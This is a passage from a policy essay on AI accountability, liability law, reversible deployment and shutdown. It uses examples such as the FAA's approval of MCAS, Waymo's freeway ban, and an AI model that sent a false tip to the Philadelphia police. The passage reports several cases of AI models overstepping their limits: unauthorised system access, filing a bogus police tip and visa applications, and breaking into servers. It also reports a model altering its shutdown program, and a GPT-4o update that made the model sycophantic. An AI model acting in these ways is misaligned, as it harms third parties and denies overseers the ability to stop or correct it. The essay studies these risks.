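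An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA could legally have refused approval, but it did not know it had a reason to. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were not fully independent either. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more say over who may act for it and penalised managers who interfere with those employees.

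An AI Office with 36 evaluators will have to rely mostly on developers' own tests, so it could easily end up in the FAA's position. Evaluators who work inside a developer but for another organisation, as monika_j and Hobbhahn propose, would at least not depend on the developer for their careers. The office could also check a few claims from each developer's safety report itself, without saying in advance which ones. It would still miss most errors, but developers would not know which claims they could safely exaggerate.

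## Accountability and liability for harm nobody could rule out

An inspector who catches a developer exaggerating needs some way to make it answer for what it did. So do the victims when a system that passed every inspection harms them anyway. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. It has three conditions:

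1. The forum can find out what the actor did (information).
2. The actor has to explain and defend its conduct, and the forum can question it (justification).
3. The forum can pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

A developer that publishes its test results is transparent, but it is accountable only if someone can question it about them. An engineer whose job is to keep the monitors running is responsible for them even if nobody asks how well she does it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and is only one possible consequence of being held to account, alongside fines, dismissal and the loss of a licence.

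*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses Bovens's conditions to rate several existing arrangements. It rates accountability for sentencing scores such as COMPAS as "strained", because the maker can keep its method secret and there is no regular forum where it must answer for errors. It gives the top rating to the FDA's regime for medical devices that use AI. As with drugs, the agency reviews evidence before sale, collects reports of harm afterwards, and can order recalls. Advisory committees also debate the evidence. These ratings are one analyst's judgement, but COMPAS is a simple statistical model that any competent reviewer could assess, so the obstacle is the lack of an institution to hold its maker to account, not the model's opacity.

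### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police web form. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to the police, and Claude filled in its form as someone who might have information about the killing. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

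Anthropic described this kind of behaviour on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a token or fee that protected data. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that a test model also sent the State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They are still a useful test of Bovens's conditions, because accountability ought to be easiest when little is at stake and the company is cooperating.

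The police got their information late, and only because Anthropic gave it to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), though Landymore says 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Nearly all of that delay was in detecting it, so a reporting deadline would not have helped much. Such deadlines tend to start at discovery, as California's 15-day limit for critical safety incidents does, which means that a company that searches less carefully has less to report.

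Even a careful search can miss incidents, and preparing for an outside review can help uncover them. Earlier in the year, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator, the company found transcripts that the scan had overlooked. They contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

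Anthropic also gave explanations. It briefed the White House, notified each agency involved, and met police officials in Philadelphia, as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*. But Anthropic's report does not name the organisations, partly at their request, and omits some details to protect their systems. The public therefore cannot judge the explanations for itself, and a police department probably has no one who can assess how a company trains its models.

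The third condition was the weakest. Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, but nobody had ordered it to do either. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House's AI task force then responded by declaring that companies across the industry must disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. According to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the visa applications spurred this first "action" by the task force. Aydogan notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

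A lawsuit over the tip would probably have failed as well, since nobody acted on it and there was no loss to compensate. Courts mostly ignore near misses, even though they can alert developers to problems before anyone is harmed. But punishing every near miss that a company reports would be a mistake, because companies would stop looking for them. In American aviation, pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could likewise be lenient with companies that report promptly and severe with those that hide incidents or make no effort to find them.

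### What a developer can be at fault for

Nobody could have proved that Claude would never send a false tip, so it makes little sense to blame Anthropic for lacking a proof. But the company could have run the exercise on copies of websites, where a false tip would not have reached anyone. Live sites are more realistic, and Anthropic might argue that the added realism was worth the risk. A court deciding a negligence claim would have to weigh that argument, because negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care.

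The American judge Learned Hand put this test into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Let B be the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Skipping the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing £10bn of harm, and a precaution costing £50m would remove the risk. The expected harm (P × L) is £100m, which is more than the precaution costs, so a developer who skips it is negligent.

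Nobody knows P for advanced AI. If one expert tells the court that it is 1% and another says 0.1%, the expected loss is £100m or £10m, and the developer is negligent only on the first figure. Courts often look instead at what other firms do, which favours the defendant if the whole industry is careless, but they do not have to accept the industry's standard. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for lacking radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

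Under negligence law, the victim bears the loss if the developer took every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays, however careful they were. American courts apply strict liability to blasting because it is dangerous even when done carefully. The argument for extending it to advanced AI is that when no amount of care can remove the doubt, the company that chose to take the risk should pay if it was wrong. Strict liability also shifts the job of estimating the probability of harm from the court to the developer, which has to do it before release and pays if its estimate is too low.

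Strict liability can also change whether a developer releases a product. Suppose that after every reasonable precaution a model still carries an expected loss of £10m, and the developer expects a profit of £6m. Under negligence the developer will release the model because other people bear the £10m loss, but under strict liability it will not, because it would have to bear that loss itself.

Strict liability may keep a valuable product off the market when most of the benefit goes to people other than the developer. If a medical model saves a hundred patients for each one it harms, the developer pays for the one and collects only the purchase price from the hundred. Even under strict liability, victims have to prove causation. If a criminal learned how to make a poison from a chatbot but could have found the same instructions in a textbook, it is unclear how much of the harm the chatbot caused.

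### The precaution a firm will not buy

Both rules assume that the developer can pay. Suppose the firm with the £50m precaution is worth £1bn. If the £10bn disaster happens, the firm can lose only its £1bn, so a 1% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of £10m.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | £100m | £10m |
| Cost of the precaution | £50m | £50m |
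| Net gain from buying it | £50m | −£40m |

The firm will therefore not buy a precaution that society should want, whether the rule is negligence or strict liability. Only a firm worth more than £5bn would gain from buying it. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The largest AI companies are worth far more than £5bn, but they could put a risky product into a small subsidiary, and some of the disasters people fear from AI would bankrupt any company.

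Legislators can make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for drivers. Suppose the firm has to carry £10bn of cover. An insurer that knows the risk will charge at least £100m if the firm skips the precaution and much less if the firm takes it, so the firm saves money by spending the £50m. The insurer also has a reason to inspect the firm's work, because it will have to pay for harm caused by any faults it misses.

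This works for cars because insurers have records of millions of accidents, but they have almost no records of rare catastrophes. Suppose developers have released 20 comparable models without a disaster. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, the chance of disaster per release could still be as high as 14%, so the fair premium for £10bn of cover could be anywhere between almost nothing and £1.4bn. One widely used model could also fail in thousands of businesses on the same day, whereas insurers rely on their customers having accidents at different times. Insurers can go bankrupt too. Some are already limiting their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

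The nuclear industry faced the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a large accident at a reactor. Under the American Price-Anderson Act, each operator now buys as much private insurance as is available, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors contribute. The two layers provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch one another. But no operator pays for damage above the cap, so the original problem remains for the largest accidents.

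*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of getting an AI agent to do a task falls quickly as AI improves, but the cost of checking its work does not, because checking takes human time. Firms then find it profitable to use agents whose work nobody has checked, and other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms carry the risk of rare, severe losses, so that careful firms do not lose out to reckless ones.

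Liability raises spending on checks. Suppose a firm uses an agent to draft contracts, and one in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs a client £100,000, which makes an expected loss of £100 per contract. A lawyer can check a contract for £40 and catches half of the mistakes, which cuts the expected loss by £50. The firm pays the lawyer if it is liable for that loss, but otherwise it saves £40 by skipping the check.

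If the contracts become so complex that a check costs £400, liability no longer makes the check worthwhile. The firm then has to simplify the contracts, stop drafting them this way, or carry on and pay for the mistakes. It might also have a second AI check them, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this creates false confidence. Their paper is theoretical, and how much more real firms would spend is an empirical question.

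### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and the new rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, now counts as a product. Claimants must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public has a right to expect, and that the defect caused their loss, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and a defect is likely.

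The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, and only individuals can claim. A patient who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice might have a case, but a company whose AI agent paid a forged invoice would not.

Manufacturers also keep a defence that matters a great deal for systems nobody can verify. They escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. An English court examined an earlier version of this defence in 2001, in a case brought by people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The suppliers knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test that could find it in a particular bag. The judge still held them liable, because he thought the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could detect it in a particular product.

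AI developers routinely publish warnings that their models may behave in unintended ways, so on this reading the defence would rarely help them. But the decision does not bind courts in the EU, and a developer could argue that the unknown risk was the specific flaw rather than the general possibility of flaws.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims easier. Once a claimant had shown that a developer or user of AI was at fault, courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Claims outside the product rules, such as one by a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected, therefore depend largely on each member state's law.

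In the United States, judges are deciding these questions under state law. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let her case proceed and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the point. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging negligence and a defective product.

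Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would let people sue developers under federal product liability law. The RISE Act, another 2025 bill, would instead shield developers from claims over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish how the systems work and where they fail. That protection rests on the assumption that a doctor who knows a system's limits can catch its mistakes.

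### Blame and the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish doubts that this is fair to the doctor. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator had little control over what happened but takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

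In 2018, one of Uber's test cars, driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but they charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

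The investigators concluded that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and could probably have avoided the crash if she had been watching the road. But they also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly, and inattention is a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that nearly always works.

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, a post on the EU's discussion site Futurium, imagines a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift. In an eight-hour day, that allows 29 seconds for each. Signing makes the radiologist legally liable, although nobody could properly review the readings at that speed. The figure is illustrative, but a hospital could easily end up with such an arrangement.

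There is a practical objection to blaming the operator as well as a moral one. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, about 86% of people approved a clearly dangerous command. Dismissing one of them would achieve little, because most replacements would do the same. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can prevent them most cheaply. Here that is the company, which can block the command or ask for fewer approvals.

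Juries can divide fault between a system's user and its maker. In August 2025, a Florida jury found a driver two-thirds at fault for a fatal crash that happened when he reached for a dropped phone while using Tesla's Autopilot. It found Tesla one-third at fault and awarded $243 million against the company, mostly in punitive damages.

### Harm that no payment can repair

A critic can object that accountability always comes too late, since compensation cannot bring back Elaine Herzberg. For ordinary accidents, the reply is that people who expect to pay for harm take more care beforehand. That reply fails if the harm is large enough, because a developer whose system might destroy the courts, or kill everyone who could sue, can expect to pay nothing for that outcome, however likely it is.

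Bovens's conditions can be met before any harm occurs. A regulator can question a developer about its safety case before release, as the FDA questions drug companies about their trials, and can fine the developer for making a false statement or failing to report a near miss.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a system causes a small harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the larger risk. In the example of the £10bn disaster, suppose that the same flaw causes 100 small failures, costing £10m each, for every disaster. If the chance of a disaster is 1%, the firm can expect one small failure. Punitive damages of £100m for each small failure would raise the firm's expected cost by £100m, which is the full expected cost of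 the disaster. A firm worth £1bn can pay that, so it will buy the £50m precaution, provided that the precaution also prevents the small failures.

Someone has to estimate the ratio of small failures to disasters, and nobody has good data on it. American courts would also have trouble with the amount, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, as they do in this example. The method also depends on small failures happening first, because if the disaster is the first failure, courts have had no earlier case in which to punish the developer.

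## Reversible and irreversible deployment

Courts can do little about a disaster that isn't preceded by smaller failures, but a developer or regulator may still be able to limit the damage by withdrawing the system. How much this helps depends on how reversible the deployment is, meaning how fully people can undo it and its effects, how quickly, and at what cost.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what a developer can do when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Tests beforehand will miss some dangers, and users may later find ways to make a model more capable than its developer expected. The paper describes five kinds of correction:

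- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering outputs
- prohibiting some uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutting the model down

In one of its imagined cases, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour. This makes it practical to run AI agents for long periods, and journalists discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit, except for pre-approved customers such as emergency services, and contacts other safety-critical customers to discuss fallback systems. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its controls.

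The company can react quickly because it planned for this kind of event and every prompt passes through its own computers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions are largely unenforceable for models that anyone can download. Even in the imagined case, limiting prompts does not repair the damage to the government. A withdrawal can succeed in one respect and fail in others, so it helps to consider separately a model's availability, its actions, its copies and people's dependence on it.

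### What a withdrawal can undo

A model's availability is the easiest part of a deployment to reverse, as long as the developer hosts the model. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release was complete the next day, and by 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours.

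The rollback restored the old model, but it could not undo what users had already done on the new one's advice. For example, it could not retract an angry resignation letter that someone had sent their boss with ChatGPT's encouragement.

An AI agent can act without waiting for a person to take its advice. If an agent pays a forged invoice for £40,000, the company can switch the agent off in seconds, but the money has gone. The company's bank can ask the receiving bank to return it, but this works only if the fraudster hasn't moved it yet. An insurer might cover the loss, but the fraudster would still have the money. Cancelling a payment before it leaves is much easier. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer when they suspect fraud.

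Copies of a model are close to impossible to recall. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Meta could turn down new applicants but could not delete the files people had already downloaded. A thief could also copy the weights of a hosted model, so a developer's ability to withdraw a model depends on keeping its weights secure.

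Permanent copies also benefit honest users. A clinic that runs a downloaded model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices.

Dependence on an AI system can make withdrawing it very disruptive, even when it is technically simple. Suppose a hospital has 12 radiologists, who each read 50 scans a day. It buys an AI system to read the scans and dismisses one radiologist every three months, so four remain after two years. A regulator then withdraws the system. Switching it off takes a minute, but the four radiologists can read only 200 of the 600 scans that arrive each day, and the backlog reaches 26,000 scans after 65 working days.

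The hospital cannot easily hire replacements if other hospitals bought the same system. In Britain, training a new radiologist takes about twelve years from the start of medical school. The four who stayed may also be out of practice. The hospital might reasonably prefer to keep using a system it knows is faulty.

### What the ability to stop is worth

Two economics papers from 1974 explain why people should demand more from a choice they cannot take back. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. Nobody can restore a valley once a company floods it for a reservoir, but a company that waits can still build the reservoir later. Anyone who expects to learn more about the valley's value therefore has a reason to wait, even if they do not mind taking risks. Economists use the term "option value" for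 the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose an AI system brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is safe, and a loss of 100 in each if it is harmful. It has a 10% chance of being harmful, and at the end of the first period everyone learns whether it is. Stopping the system brings a loss of c.

| Choice | If safe (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
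| Launch with no way to stop | 20 | −200 | −2 |
| Launch, and stop if harmful | 20 | −100 − c | 8 − c/10 |
| Learn the truth without launching, then launch if safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If stopping causes no loss, the ability to stop raises the value of a launch from −2 to 8. The system is just as dangerous in the first period, and the whole improvement comes from avoiding a 10% chance of losing another 100 in the second.

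The cost of stopping, c, can cancel this benefit. When c is 80, launching is no better than never launching, and when c is 100, stopping costs as much as it saves. In the hospital, c rises with every dismissal. Managers who approved the system because they could stop using it may find two years later that stopping is too expensive.

The ability to stop is also worth less when a system can do more damage in the first period. If a harmful system would cause a loss of 180 before anyone knew it was harmful, launching would be worth nothing even if stopping it caused no further loss. If the system might kill everyone, there might be no second period in which to stop it, which is one reason some people favour a ban.

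Waiting is worth 9 because it avoids the first period's expected loss of 1. But this only works if the developer can learn the truth without a launch, such as through a test that the system cannot recognise. If only a launch can reveal the truth, a developer who waits will know no more in the second period than in the first. Launching then has an expected value of −1, so the developer would do best never to launch, and would give up the 8 that a launch with free stopping offers.

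David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, wrote in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before people know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap to discover and correct.

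In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a similar dilemma for governments, which may lock in bad rules if they act too early and lose the chance to act if they wait. Winter and Bullock want governments to build their ability to regulate now by hiring experts, gathering information from developers, protecting whistleblowers and preparing to test models. They expect this to place negligible burdens on AI companies.

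Much of this seems sensible, and Frances Kelsey's experience with thalidomide shows how much a competent official with the right powers can achieve. But even a government with excellent experts can lose its best options if developers publish a model's weights or hospitals dismiss their staff. Keeping those options open may require limits on deployment, which would place some burden on companies.

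### Designing a deployment that people can undo

A developer can release a system in stages to try to find out whether it is harmful while risking a smaller loss. In the two-period example, releasing the system to only 10% of users at first cuts the first period's expected loss from 1 to 0.1. If this trial is certain to reveal whether the system is harmful, the plan is worth 8.9, almost as much as finding out without any launch.

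If the trial detects only half of all harmful systems, however, the developer will release the other half to everyone in the second period, and the value of the plan falls to 3.9. The trial has to detect at least 91% of harmful systems to do better than a full launch that always reveals whether the system is harmful and can be stopped without loss.

A trial release can miss a fault, as happened with an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Those users seemed to like it, unsurprisingly, because the fault was that the model told people what they wanted to hear. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users. A staged release therefore needs to measure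 harm as well as user satisfaction, and it needs someone with the authority to delay the next stage.

Limits on irreversible actions reduce the damage that a system can do before anyone stops it. For an agent that makes payments, the largest possible loss is

payments per hour × largest payment × hours until the agent stops

If an agent is allowed to make 200 payments an hour of up to £500 each, and people take eight hours to notice a fault and stop it, the company can lose at most £800,000. The company can lower that limit by reducing the number of payments per hour, their maximum size or the response time, without knowing what will go wrong. It can also hold payments to new accounts for a day, so that it can cancel them without loss if it discovers a fault in that time.

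How quickly a company can stop the agent depends partly on preparation. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends setting thresholds for action in advance and logging the system's behaviour continuously. O'Brien and colleagues add that a company should decide beforehand who may order a shutdown, and should reserve the right in its contracts to restrict the model. Otherwise staff may spend the first hours of an emergency looking for someone to approve the shutdown, or worrying that customers will sue.

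A company should also rehearse the rollback. Even though OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o, it needed a day to restore it without disrupting the service. A company that has never tried a rollback may discover that nobody remembers how to start the old version, or that it cannot read files the new one has changed. Rehearsing also shows how long a rollback takes, so a regulator can consider how much damage the system could do in that time.

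The hospital could stay prepared by keeping more radiologists and having them read some scans without the AI system. This would cost money every year, and a manager might see it as waste. In the two-period example, a measure that reduces the cost of stopping from 80 to 20 is worth up to 6, even with a 90% chance that it will never be needed. Independent readings would also reveal some of the system's errors, so the hospital might find out sooner that it had to stop.

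Someone outside the company may need the legal power to order it to withdraw a model, because a company that does so loses money and reputation, and may lose customers to competitors who carry on. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers and regulators to agree on a common approach. An order can require a company to switch off a hosted model and law-abiding businesses to stop using a downloaded one, but it will not stop a criminal who has a copy from using it.

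### Whether limits can replace proof

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Wesley Shu and Peng Wei make limits on irreversible power the foundation of AI safety. They argue that nobody has to prove an AI system always correct if three conditions hold:

1. No AI system has the authority to take irreversible decisions, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure.
2. No AI system directly controls critical resources, such as weapons, computing clusters or privileged passwords.
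3. An AI system's authority to expand its own abilities and permissions grows no faster than a small rate set by outsiders, unless they approve more.

From these conditions they derive a theorem, according to which the most powerful decision-maker will always be a human institution. They measure power by a quantity called control mass:

control mass = rate of decisions × average impact × reach × share that take effect without real outside reversal

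"Reach" is the number of places where each decision takes effect. According to the proof, the three conditions cap the control mass of any AI system below that of the leading human institution.

If we count only irreversible decisions, the result is trivially true, because the first condition sets the last factor to zero for those decisions. The AI system's control mass is therefore zero.

The result does not follow if we count all decisions. Suppose a company's board makes one decision a week with an impact of 1,000, and nobody outside can reverse it. An AI agent makes a million decisions a week, such as granting small refunds, with an impact of 0.01 each, and half of them take effect without real review. With a reach of 1 for both, the board's control mass is 1,000 and the agent's is 5,000, although all three conditions hold. In the paper's model, an AI system's decision rate also keeps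 rising as long as people supply it with computing power, and none of the conditions limits that supply.

The theorem therefore assumes most of its conclusion. People will keep irreversible power if they never give it to AI systems. Shu and Wei say that the theorem does not make AI systems harmless and that its main limitation is the lack of evidence from real organisations.

Their practical advice holds despite these problems. Limits on authority, such as a cap on the size of payments, greatly reduce what engineers have to prove, though they do not remove the need for proof.

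People still have to decide which actions are irreversible. Shu and Wei define these as decisions with a large expected cost of reversal, and someone has to estimate that cost in advance. The cost can also change. The hospital could easily replace the first radiologist it dismissed but not the eighth.

The person who authorises an irreversible action also has to judge it well, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to do so. Shu and Wei recognise the danger of poor judgement, but their theorem counts the human institution's formal authority in full, regardless of how well the institution judges.

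### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo's driverless taxis tested reversibility in practice in 2026. Nobody has proved that the cars are safe, but by the end of June they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

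Waymo chose how to analyze its crashes and has an interest in the result, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data so others can repeat the analysis. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

Waymo's own comparison cannot show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because fatal crashes are so rare that human drivers would have only a handful over the same distance. It also excludes freeways, where the cars have driven relatively few miles.

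In April and May 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, counted 13 cases of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Waymo recalled its cars in June to correct this with new software. The recall covered almost 4,000 cars, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

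The correction did not work well enough. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. That week, three cars entered a construction site on Highway 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another car drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

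On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. The company then also stopped using freeways in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the ban was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California.

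The DMV could act within days because Waymo needs a permit, and the company could comply quickly because it controls every car. Nobody had been hurt in the freeway incidents, but the DMV, unlike a court, did not have to wait for an injury. It also restricted only the part of the service that was going wrong, so the taxis kept running on city streets, where their record is good. O'Brien and colleagues recommend this kind of targeted correction.

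Withdrawing a service is much easier than repairing it. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned cars that did not respond properly to police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed the software update two weeks earlier. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy.

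The same article describes an NHTSA investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed a fix. An update may therefore not solve the problem, so it makes sense for the DMV to require evidence before it lifts the ban.

Waymo expands in steps, from closed courses to phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Its deployment comes close to meeting the three conditions drawn from Parnas: each car can hurt only the people near it, its mistakes are visible to police and other drivers, and passengers who lose a freeway ride can take an ordinary taxi. Withdrawing the cars would be much harder in a city that had closed its bus routes because of them.

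### Harm from stopping, and systems that do not stop

Shutting down an AI system can also hurt people. According to Waymo, its cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. By those figures, if a regulator took the cars off those streets and people drove the same distance instead, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

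This is a good argument against shutting down a whole service because of a fault in one part. It does not justify keeping the cars on freeways, because Waymo has not shown that they are safer there. RAND's conclusion is also about cars that are already safer than human drivers, and perhaps nobody knows whether a new AI system is safer than the people who would otherwise do its work.

People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. A developer that expects such a reaction may hesitate to withdraw a model even for safety reasons. Fallbacks and advance warning would make the decision easier, though there may be no time to warn users if the model is dangerous.

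A series of small, reversible steps can add up to an irreversible one. The hospital could have undone any single dismissal, and its managers never decided to depend on the system. Shu and Wei describe how companies might first let AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then use more tools and handle exceptions. Each step saves money, while the loss of control is hard to see. Staff leave, and the procedures for working without the system fall out of use.

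Small risks also accumulate. If each action independently carries a one-in-a-million risk of contributing to an irreversible loss, a million actions carry a 63% chance of at least one. A supervisor who approves all of them because each risk is negligible will be right almost every time, but will probably still allow a disaster.

The remedy is to limit the total as well as each step. A hospital could commit at the start to employing at least eight radiologists, and a company could cap the number of risky actions an agent may take in a year. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o. It tested several changes separately and each looked beneficial, but it thinks that together they may have produced the model's flattery.

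The most serious difficulty is that a capable system might prevent people from stopping it, or cause damage before they can. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, OpenAI's model o3 was solving a series of maths problems and had been told to allow itself to be shut down. In 7 of 100 runs, it altered the shutdown program. The situation was artificial, and the model could only interfere because it had access to the program. Developers can put the off switch on a separate computer that the model cannot access, but such barriers can fail, as they did before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

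In the two-period example, suppose that stopping is free but fails with probability s when the system is harmful. A launch is then worth

8 − 10s

The launch is worth 8 if stopping always works, 0 if stopping fails four times in five, and −2 if it always fails, the same as a launch that nobody can stop.

Ordinary shutdown drills show how quickly staff can switch off a model that does not interfere. They do not measure s, the chance that shutdown fails when the model is harmful, because a harmful model may be the kind most likely to interfere. Developers could estimate s better by having a team of experts, or another AI model, try to defeat the shutdown. If the shutdown still worked, that would show only that it works against opponents about as capable as those tested.

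## Rival policies drawn from the same premise

Some people argue that if a capable system might defeat its own shutdown, and nobody can prove that it won't, nobody should build it. Others accept the same premise but want a numerical limit on risk, release under close supervision, or rules about how people use AI. These groups disagree mainly about who has to show what before a release, and about how bad the worst outcome could be.

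### How the same doubt leads to opposite decisions

Suppose a new system would bring £10m in benefits, and tests show only that the chance of a disaster costing £1bn is between 0 and 0.3%. The expected loss is then at most £3m, so a regulator should allow the release even on the most pessimistic estimate.

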